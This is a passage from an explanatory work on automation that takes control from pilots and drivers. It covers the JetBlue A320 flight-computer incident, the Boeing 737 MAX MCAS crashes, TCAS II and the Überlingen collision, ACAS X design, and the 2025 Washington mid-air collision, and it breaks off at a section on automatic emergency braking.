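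### The 2025 JetBlue pitch-down and the software recall

On 30 October 2025 JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down by itself at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces NTSB records, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

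Reports soon focused on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft's pitch and roll. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that JetBlue replaced the second of the aircraft's two units. An early official notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says the event probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

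Airbus then gave a different kind of explanation in an alert to airlines on 28 November, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* (2026). It said that one type of ELAC running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the structure. European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, in most cases by going back to the earlier software. Until then, airlines could make only short ferry flights without passengers. US regulators issued a matching order. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that disruption in the United States was limited.

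The cause is less certain than the quick recall might suggest. In January 2026, the NTSB called the software design only "a possible contributing factor" and said the investigation was ongoing. Passengers have sued JetBlue and Airbus. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their complaint points out that the French notice mentions the switchover but not solar radiation, and it alleges that JetBlue already knew of such a problem. The notice is weak support for these allegations because it repeats preliminary US information from before Airbus's alert. The switchover and solar radiation explanations may also be compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could have caused the switch to the other.

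These accounts do not report that the angle-of-attack protection engaged, so the aircraft probably did not enforce a limit wrongly. The case is still relevant because the same computers enforce the limits and carry out the pilot's commands, so a fault in them could produce the overload that the load limit exists to prevent.

### Do the limits prevent accidents?

Loss of control in flight has long been among the deadliest kinds of airline accident, and envelope protection is mainly meant to prevent it. Airbus's own accident statistics show that the newest generation of airliners, which have fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection, has a much lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the generation before. The difference is large enough that the protections probably account for part of it.

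It is hard to say how much these limits have improved safety, because the newer aircraft also have better displays and more reliable systems, and airlines have improved their training over the same years. The newest generation in these statistics also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose limits pilots can override by applying more force to the controls, so the comparison provides very little evidence about whether hard limits are better than soft ones.

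Fatal accidents are also too rare for precise comparisons between fleets. Suppose two fleets make the same number of flights, and one has two fatal loss-of-control accidents while the other has six. If the fleets were equally safe, a split at least this favourable to the first fleet would still occur by chance about 14% of the time.

The result also depends on which events analysts count. Air France 447 stalled after losing its protections, so it belongs in an assessment of whether Airbus's whole design prevents stalls, but not in an assessment of normal law alone. Most successful interventions never appear in accident statistics; the 2012 approach to Paris, for example, is public only because the BEA investigated it.

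Recorded flight data could provide better evidence by showing how often the protections engage and how often they do so on false readings. The BFU collected such analyses from several sources to find out how often angle-of-attack sensors had stuck. But the analyses used different methods, which the BFU did not fully know, and it left the probability of another such event for further investigation.

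## The Boeing 737 MAX and takeover on a false sensor reading

The Lufthansa crew in 2014 had nearly an hour to work out why their aircraft kept lowering its nose, but two Boeing 737 MAX crews had a similar fault close to the ground and only minutes to deal with it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because one angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading.

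### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s and redesigned engine housings. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already high. Near a stall, a pilot should have to pull harder and harder to raise the nose. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle that way.

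MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the hinged tailplane. The pilot's control column moves only the elevators, smaller surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. Pilots trim the aircraft by using electric switches to adjust the stabiliser until they no longer need to push or pull on the column. The stabiliser's position is measured in units of one degree, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down trim. When MCAS trimmed the nose down, the pilot had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

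The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes two features that made a false activation hard to stop. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back cut off any nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches, as long as the measured angle stayed high.

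If MCAS moves the stabiliser *a* units nose-down each time and the pilot reverses *b* of them, the stabiliser is *n*(*a* − *b*) units further nose-down after *n* rounds. A pilot who fully reverses each movement can go on indefinitely, but one who reverses only 1.5 of every 2.5 units loses 4 units in four rounds.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The aircraft's two flight control computers alternated from flight to flight, and each read the sensor on its own side. MCAS had no voting between sensors of the kind Airbus uses.

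### More power, same hazard rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees per activation and removed the load-factor condition, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS.

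Boeing's pilots tried the stronger version in a simulator, and the company kept its hazard rating at "major". That rating covers failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload, and it is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing justified the rating by assuming that pilots would promptly correct an unwanted activation.

The rating mattered because US rules do not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would fail to recover, relying on one sensor would have been much harder to defend.

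### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018 engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to landing. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes.

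When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began trimming the nose down. They reversed it with their electric switches several times, then noticed the pattern. The captain used the stabiliser cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and left it off. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the copilot flew the plane because the captain's display was unreliable. The copilot trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, using a wheel beside the seats.

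The captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light. He left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches, so neither the engineers in Jakarta nor the next crew learned what had happened or what had fixed it.

### Lion Air flight 610

The next morning the stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. Within a minute, the pilots also got warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. An alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors should have appeared too, but a software error made it work only with an optional display that Lion Air hadn't bought.

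The flaps finished retracting at 23:22:33 UTC, and automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8 in about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS works only with the flaps up, so extending them stopped it for nearly two minutes, though nothing suggests the crew knew why. They then retracted the flaps, and MCAS resumed at 23:25:27.

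Over the next five minutes the captain countered it 21 times. Meanwhile the first officer spent more than a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud. The checklist was reasonable for the alarms they had, but it did not deal with the trim. He also had to answer air traffic control, which kept sending new headings.

At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, apparently without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. KNKT gives the stabiliser's position and the first officer's pull in the last minute:

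| Time (UTC) | Trim | Stabiliser afterwards | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic nose-down, 8 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 23:31:08 | First officer nose-up, 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
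| 23:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 23:31:46 | First officer, 2 seconds | | |

In those rounds the automation trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. US certification rules allow a design to require at most 75 pounds of pull, applied briefly with two hands. By 23:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS activated once more at 23:31:53, and the recording ended a second later. All 189 people aboard died.

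After the accident the FAA ordered airlines to tell 737 MAX pilots about the symptoms and to stress the cutout switches, which were to stay off for the rest of the flight. The 737 MAX stayed in service, although that December the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the design.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had this procedure, and the recordings show that they used its central step. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor's reading began to go wrong at 05:38:44 UTC, just after lift-off. It soon reached 74.5 degrees, far too high for an airliner in a normal climb, while the right sensor read about 15. The captain's stick shaker started.

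The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it stayed on for only 32 seconds. At 05:40:00, with the flaps up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The ground-proximity system sounded "Don't sink", and the captain was pulling back on the control column with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units. MCAS activated again at 05:40:22. He then held the trim switches for nine seconds, and the first officer suggested using the stabiliser trim cutout switches.

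The pilots switched off the trim motor at about 05:40:38. When MCAS triggered a third time five seconds later, the stabiliser did not move. But it was now stuck at 2.3 units, half its value before the first activation. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. The certification limit for a sustained pull is 10 pounds.

The pilots were supposed to be able to correct the trim with the hand wheel. At 05:41:47 the captain asked about the trim, and nine seconds later the first officer reported that turning it manually was not working. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots, and the air load on the tail most likely made the wheel too stiff. The engines had stayed near take-off power. The pilots could have reduced it, but the false reading had also left the automatic throttle without valid commands, and they received no explicit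 alert about this.

The cutout switches that had saved the earlier Lion Air flight stopped MCAS here too, but they left the stabilizer trimmed nose-down. The earlier crew had reversed the unwanted trim electrically before cutting off the motor. The Ethiopian captain needed about 12 more seconds of electric trim, at roughly 0.2 units per second, to get back to 4.6 units. The FAA's order mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching it off, but that was a lot to recall with the column shaking and a pull-up warning sounding.

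With no other way to move the stabiliser, the crew turned the motor back on at about 05:43:11. They trimmed the nose up twice, but only briefly. MCAS activated ten seconds later and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0. The nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it in 3.5 seconds. The recording ended at 05:43:44, and all 157 people aboard died.

Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report names only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause. In its comments, NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Both views can be right, because the aircraft would not have needed recovering without MCAS, and its high speed made recovery harder.

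### How fast Boeing assumed pilots would respond

Boeing expected pilots to pull back on the column and then trim away the force, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS*. If the trim kept running, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. It took these assumptions from FAA guidance, which said a pilot would take "immediate action" to reduce such forces.

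A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidelines allowed pilots four seconds to respond. It also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. On the accident flights, after the automatic trim began, the Lion Air captain took about 11 seconds to start trimming the nose up, and the Ethiopian captain took about 14 seconds.

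The NTSB objected more to how Boeing had tested the number than to the number itself. Like the owner of Salem Unit 2, Boeing had tested the easier case. In the simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots coped. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots did not also have to deal with the stick shaker or with disagreeing speed and altitude readings.

The board made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It said manufacturers should consider every alert that a fault could produce, and reduce the harm done when pilots don't respond as expected. It also said the FAA should develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and standards for displays that show a crew what to do first. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman as saying "We have found a gap" between the assumptions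 and the crews' real behaviour.

Of the three flights known to have had a false activation, two crashed. If crews failed only once in 100 such events, the rate the NRC once assumed for reactor operators under stress, the chance of at least two of the three flights crashing would be about 1 in 3,400. Other false activations may have ended harmlessly and gone unreported, but there would have to have been a great many for a failure rate of 1 in 100 to be plausible.

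### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS in three ways before the FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020:

- MCAS now compares both sensors, a change also reported in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, it switches off for the rest of the flight.
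- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up with the column alone.

The first change would have prevented both accidents, since the sensors differed by about 21 degrees on one flight and up to 59 on the other. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which is wrong, but MCAS can shut off either way because the aircraft can fly safely without it. The comparison would not catch two sensors that gave the same wrong reading, as the frozen pair on the Lufthansa aircraft did, but the other two changes would limit the harm. The FAA also required simulator training and a working alert for disagreeing sensors.

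Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and explain how it can fail. Safety assessments must use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond.

The act also required airliners certified from the end of 2022 to have a modern system for ranking alerts. Congress then exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, whose certification was running late. In exchange, it required Boeing to give the MAX fleet a third, calculated source of angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The exemption kept the MAX cockpits alike, which helps pilots who move between them, but it left the older alerting system in place.

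In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments. The revision mainly concerns hidden faults and combinations of failures, so it does less to address the mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond.

### Wrong, strong and silent

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) treat the two accidents as an example of a general danger. They call a machine literal-minded if it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. MCAS did what would have been right for an aircraft about to stall, but the aircraft was climbing normally.

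Such a machine is "strong" if it has the authority to act on its mistake, and "silent" if the crew can't see what it is doing or why. MCAS was both. Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The main sign that it had activated was the trim wheel turning, which also happens in ordinary flight. Dekker and Woods add that the automation was difficult to redirect. To stop MCAS, the pilots had to switch off their own electric trim as well, because either cutout switch disconnected both. Earlier 737s had a separate switch for each.

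They also criticise how engineers drew the boundary of the system. If "MCAS" means only the control software, it never failed, because it did what its designers intended with the data it received. But a pilot has to deal with the sensor, the software, the alerts and the switches together.

The lack of an indication that MCAS was active explains the crash of Lion Air 610 better than that of Ethiopian 302. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches within 38 seconds of the first activation, but by then they were physically unable to recover. Better displays might have saved Lion Air 610, but a limit on MCAS's strength would have helped Ethiopian 302 more. Comparing two sensors, an ordinary repair, would have prevented both crashes, although Dekker and Woods are wary of treating each accident as a design flaw with its own repair.

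### Whether MCAS was a takeover system

Supporters of automatic takeover can fairly reply that MCAS was designed as a handling aid, not as a takeover system. Auto GCAS acts because a pilot has failed to pull up, whereas MCAS activated whether or not the pilot was coping. The accidents are therefore not evidence of how many lives a well-designed takeover can save.

A machine's authority depends on what it can do, whatever its designers call it. MCAS could move the most powerful pitch control on the aircraft against the pilot's pull, without the pilot's consent and without notifying the pilot. Because it was called a handling aid, MCAS did not get the scrutiny that engineers gave Auto GCAS, whose first rule was to do no harm.

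The accidents show that the response-time criterion also applies when a machine acts wrongly, because people must be fast enough to stop it, often in the same few seconds. A designer who justifies the takeover by assuming that pilots are slow can't then assume that they are fast when assessing its failures. One solution is to make the machine's action weak enough that people have time to correct it. Even if the redesigned MCAS acts on a false reading, a pilot can keep the nose up just by pulling on the column.

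## Mid-air collision avoidance, where the machine decides and the pilot flies

When two airliners are about to collide, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) works out which should climb and which should descend, and announces this in each cockpit. Unlike MCAS, which moved the tail without telling the pilots, TCAS II cannot move the controls on most aircraft. It only recommends an action, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but pilots train to obey it immediately, even if an air traffic controller is telling them to do the opposite.

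The United States required such a system on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the current rate of collisions involving jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Radar, training and procedures also improved over that period, so TCAS II accounts for only part of the fall.

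### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

An airliner's transponder answers radio interrogations with a coded reply that includes the aircraft's altitude. TCAS II interrogates nearby transponders every five seconds, or every second when the threat is greater. The delay before a reply arrives gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast the distance is shrinking. The system cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

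The computer then estimates tau, the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

tau = distance / closing speed

Two jets 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 20 seconds. If one aircraft is drifting slowly towards another, tau stays long even when they are very near, so the computer also applies a minimum distance. The computer similarly estimates the time until they reach the same altitude.

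The first alert is a traffic advisory, which helps the crew look for the other aircraft. Pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre in response to it. If the threat grows, a resolution advisory follows, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep to a certain vertical speed.

According to Katz and colleagues, the computer chooses a resolution advisory in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that leaves enough separation. In their example, the aircraft need 400 feet. Stopping the climb would not provide that, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so the computer advises that rate instead of 2,500.

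Both projections allow the pilot five seconds to begin. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Appreciating Value*, an account of US guidance on the system, gives the rest of the expected response, which is a pull or push of 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute. If the computer later strengthens or reverses the advisory, the pilot has only two and a half seconds. From level flight, the height gained or lost by the closest approach is

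v(T − d) − v²/(2a)

where T is the warning time, d the pilot's delay, v the vertical speed and a the acceleration. With 25 seconds of warning, a pilot who responds as expected moves about 460 feet. Each further second of delay costs 25 feet.

If the pilots respond in opposite directions, these figures add up to about 920 feet. TCAS II must therefore coordinate the two aircraft. The computer on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects a direction first and sends the other computer a message, "do not climb" or "do not descend", which restricts it to the opposite direction. But if one pilot flies against the advisory, both aircraft move the same way and gain almost no separation.

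### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two screens, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and part of the conflict warning system.

The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, as the Tupolev was starting down, TCAS II issued an instruction to climb to its crew and an instruction to descend to the 757's crew. The 757's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his own instruction and the crew continued down. TCAS II then instructed the Tupolev to climb faster and the 757 to descend faster. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

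Either instruction alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. The controller did not know about the advisories because his screen did not show them, and the 757's crew had no time to tell him before he repeated the order. The Tupolev crew had received the controller's order before their advisory.

The German investigators found the crew's rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collision and TCAS II as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, a Japan Airlines 747 had descended on a controller's order despite a TCAS advisory to climb and narrowly missed a DC-10.

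In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Controllers must stop giving an aircraft instructions about separation once they learn that its crew is responding to an advisory. Stall, wind-shear and ground warnings still take priority over these advisories. According to the US guidance, a crew that doesn't respond effectively to an advisory takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

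Two crews who cannot talk to each other need to follow the same source, and only TCAS II coordinates its instructions between the cockpits in those last seconds. That justifies the change even though the computer can be wrong. Engineers also updated the software, and version 7.1 is better at reversing an advisory when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending, as they were over Überlingen.

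### How pilots actually respond

Programmes that monitor TCAS II in service have found that some pilots do not follow their resolution advisories and that others respond too slowly or too aggressively, according to SESAR JU's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study by Europe's air traffic research partnership. The study describes failure to follow advisories as the factor that most reduces the benefit of TCAS II.

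US regulators were more reassuring the same year. In guidance described by Rosenkrans, they reported that failures to respond as trained had fallen to a very low level, and that most of the remaining failures involved pilots who could see the other aircraft or were flying parallel approaches in good weather. The system doesn't account for pilots agreeing to keep apart by sight, so a pilot who has agreed to do this may be right that an advisory is unnecessary. But the regulators also mentioned crews who failed to respond after losing sight of the other aircraft or identifying the wrong one.

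The wording of one advisory also misled some pilots in Europe. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was meant to make them climb or descend more slowly, but they did the reverse. EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2010-03* (2010) defends the European regulator's plan to require version 7.1, which announces "Level off, level off" instead. EASA estimated that the known faults of the older version would cause a collision in European airspace about once every three years. Boeing blamed cockpits that show the guidance only on the vertical speed indicator, but EASA replied that the mistake also occurred in cockpits with the newer display.

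The FAA objected that its own data showed no cases of pilots unintentionally doing the opposite of what this advisory required. It also thought the European estimate of one collision every three years was 8 to 16 times too high, which would mean one every 24 to 48 years. Europe had no collisions of this kind in the eight years after Überlingen, which supported the FAA's view of the rate. If they happened every three years on average, the chance of having none in that time would be about 7%. The new wording was still an improvement, since it is hard to mistake "level off" for an order to climb faster.

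A rough calculation shows how much missing responses matter. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS II divides the risk of collision by about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both pilots respond. Suppose that each pilot independently fails to respond 20% of the time, and that an aircraft whose pilot doesn't respond counts as unequipped. Both respond in 64% of encounters, one in 32% and neither in 4%. The remaining risk is

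0.64/62 + 0.32/8 + 0.04 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% of the risk without the system. With perfect compliance it would be 1.6%, so one pilot in five failing to respond makes the remaining risk more than five times as high.

### Connecting the advisory to the autopilot

Airbus has dealt with the problem by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, a design European regulators first certified on the A380. The autopilot follows the resolution advisory and returns to the selected altitude once the conflict is over. A pilot who prefers to fly by hand gets guidance bars on the main display, which make it harder to overreact or go the wrong way.

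SESAR JU mainly wanted to know what would happen if every type of aircraft with TCAS II had the autopilot coupling. The researchers generated encounters from a statistical model of European traffic and simulated them with pilots flying and with autopilots flying. They varied the autopilot's delay, how hard it manoeuvred and how many aircraft had the coupling. They also assumed that 20% of pilots without the coupling ignore their advisories overall, with 30% doing so below about 5,000 feet and 10% above.

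The study measured the same risk ratio as for ground avoidance, here as a percentage and for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With realistic pilots and no coupling, the ratio was 33.2%. The table gives the result when every TCAS II aircraft has the coupling and the autopilot manoeuvres at 0.25 g:

| Autopilot's delay | Pilots who ignore advisories still do | Aircraft follow every advisory |
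|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

With a four-second delay, flying the advisories more promptly and accurately lowers the ratio by only about 2 percentage points. Getting the remaining 20% of aircraft to respond lowers it by another 18 points. A slow autopilot can make things worse, because it is slow to follow an advisory that the computer has strengthened or reversed. SESAR JU recommended a delay of no more than four seconds.

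The right-hand column is a best case. If pilots ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft, some will disconnect the autopilot too, and the true figure will lie between the columns. Airbus was also among the organisations that reviewed and approved the study. Coupling should still help when a pilot is startled, confused or busy, since the aircraft then responds without the pilot having to decide.

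A faster response could also allow the computer to wait longer before issuing an advisory. The researchers tried issuing advisories three seconds later, with an autopilot that reacted in two seconds. Near mid-air collisions still fell by about 60%, and some needless advisories disappeared, such as those for aircraft about to level off a safe 1,000 feet apart. The delay made the outcome worse in one rare kind of encounter. In one simulation, with the normal timing, the aircraft descended and passed 1,200 feet from the other. With the later timing, the computer commanded a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, the other aircraft then began to climb too, and they passed 50 feet apart.

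The international pilots' federation accepts automatic responses under certain conditions. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014) asks that:

- pilots can disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre, or fly it by hand
- the system warns them before it changes the flight path
- the manoeuvre resolves the conflict without straying too far from the cleared path or injuring people in the cabin
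- the display shows that the manoeuvre will avoid the other aircraft
- the system does not act below 1,500 feet, where it might interfere with take-offs and landings.

These conditions turn an advisory into something close to level 6, at which the machine acts unless the person objects. They also resemble those for Auto GCAS, the fighter system that pulls the aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground. The manoeuvre now goes ahead even if the pilot is slow or undecided, but a pilot with a reason to refuse can still stop it.

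### How ACAS X weighs false alerts against missed ones

TCAS II consists of many hand-written rules, and engineers found that a small change to one could have unexpected effects elsewhere. It also projects a single future, in which both aircraft hold their course until the pilot responds exactly on time. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers computed in advance.

Katz and colleagues explain how the table represents an encounter by a few quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For each combination, it lists the expected cost of every possible advisory, including none. In simplified form the cost of choosing advisory a in situation s is

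Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate penalty, which is very large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The sum covers every situation s′ that might follow a moment later, weighted by its probability P, assuming the computer makes the best choice a′ from then on. The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards.

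The probabilities allow for random changes in the other aircraft's rate of climb and for pilots who respond late. In ACAS X's model, a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in each second. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, but about 11% of pilots would still not have begun after ten. In flight, the sensors do not measure the situation exactly, so the computer averages each advisory's penalties over the situations the aircraft may be in and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

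An invented example shows the trade-off between false and missed alerts. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. An advisory now leaves a 0.1% chance of collision, so its expected penalty is 10 + 10 = 20. If the computer waits, there is an 80% chance that the aircraft will pass safely without an advisory. In the other 20% of cases, it must issue the advisory later, when the chance of collision is 1%. The expected penalty of waiting is therefore 0.2 × (10 + 100) = 22, so the computer should alert now.

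If the cost of an advisory is set at 20 instead, the figures become 30 for advising now and 24 for waiting, so the computer should wait. Waiting avoids four out of five advisories but doubles the chance of collision from 0.1% to 0.2%. As in Inagaki's model of the take-off decision, someone has to set the costs beforehand. ACAS X needed 15 months of tuning, and regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations all had an interest in the balance between fewer advisories and a lower risk of collision.

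The method makes some choices that a person writing rules might not have thought of. When two aircraft are at almost the same height and there is still time, it can be better to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. If a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, the table may give no advisory, because the method penalizes every advisory and one can no longer help.

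The developers report far fewer unwanted alerts than with TCAS II. They tested the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, in 279 scripted encounters and then flew it around the United States for nine months. But the table can be no more reliable than the traffic model it is based on, and helicopters near an airport may fly quite differently from airliners in cruise.

### The 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS II worked as designed. It gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction on how to avoid it.

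The jet was too low for a resolution advisory. Wagner (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB, that TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when descending, or below 1,100 feet when climbing. The designers chose these heights to limit nuisance alerts. Aircraft near an airport often pass close together on purpose, and an aircraft about to land has little room to descend. One case US guidance lists for switching resolution advisories off is a take-off towards a helicopter that the crew can see.

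The NTSB blamed the collision mainly on the FAA, which had let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to separate them from airliners and had not acted on warnings. A collision avoidance system is the last protection when such arrangements fail, but here it did not cover the area where the other protections were weakest. Connecting TCAS II to the autopilot would have made no difference, because there was no resolution advisory for the autopilot to follow.

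Investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but it has the same height limits. When they lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a trial version of ACAS Xr, which is meant for rotorcraft, cut the risk by more than half without any change to the jet.

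A simpler device, ADS-B In, would have given the earliest alert. It receives the position broadcasts that most aircraft in controlled airspace must send through ADS-B Out, but US rules do not require those aircraft to carry it. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports a simulation in which ADS-B In alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. ADS-B In only warns, so the crew would still have had to find the helicopter at night and decide what to do, but they would have had time to do both.

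NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report, makes 50 recommendations. In its letter to the FAA, NTSB (2026) asks the agency to:

- require ADS-B In with an audible alert wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory
- require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system, and retrofit existing ones
- study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advisories at lower heights, and require the change if it could
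- require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports once a standard exists
- make spoken traffic alerts state where the other aircraft is and whether it is climbing or descending.

The board was right to ask for a study of the height limits before any change to them. The board's simulations show what lower limits would have done in this accident, but not how many safe landings they would interrupt. Pilots who often get needless orders to climb just before touchdown may stop obeying them, and the benefit of TCAS II depends on pilots following its orders.

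Progress has been slow. The House and the Senate had each passed a bill by July 2026 but had not agreed on a common text (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026). In September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including the FAA's position on requiring ADS-B In (Ryan, *NTSB*, 2026).

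## Automatic emergency braking in cars

A driver about to hit the car in front has far less time to act than an airline pilot warned by TCAS II. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) therefore applies the brakes if the driver has not, rather than only advising the driver to brake. Almost all new cars sold in the United States have AEB, so it is probably the most widespread machine that takes control from its operator.

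### From detection to full braking

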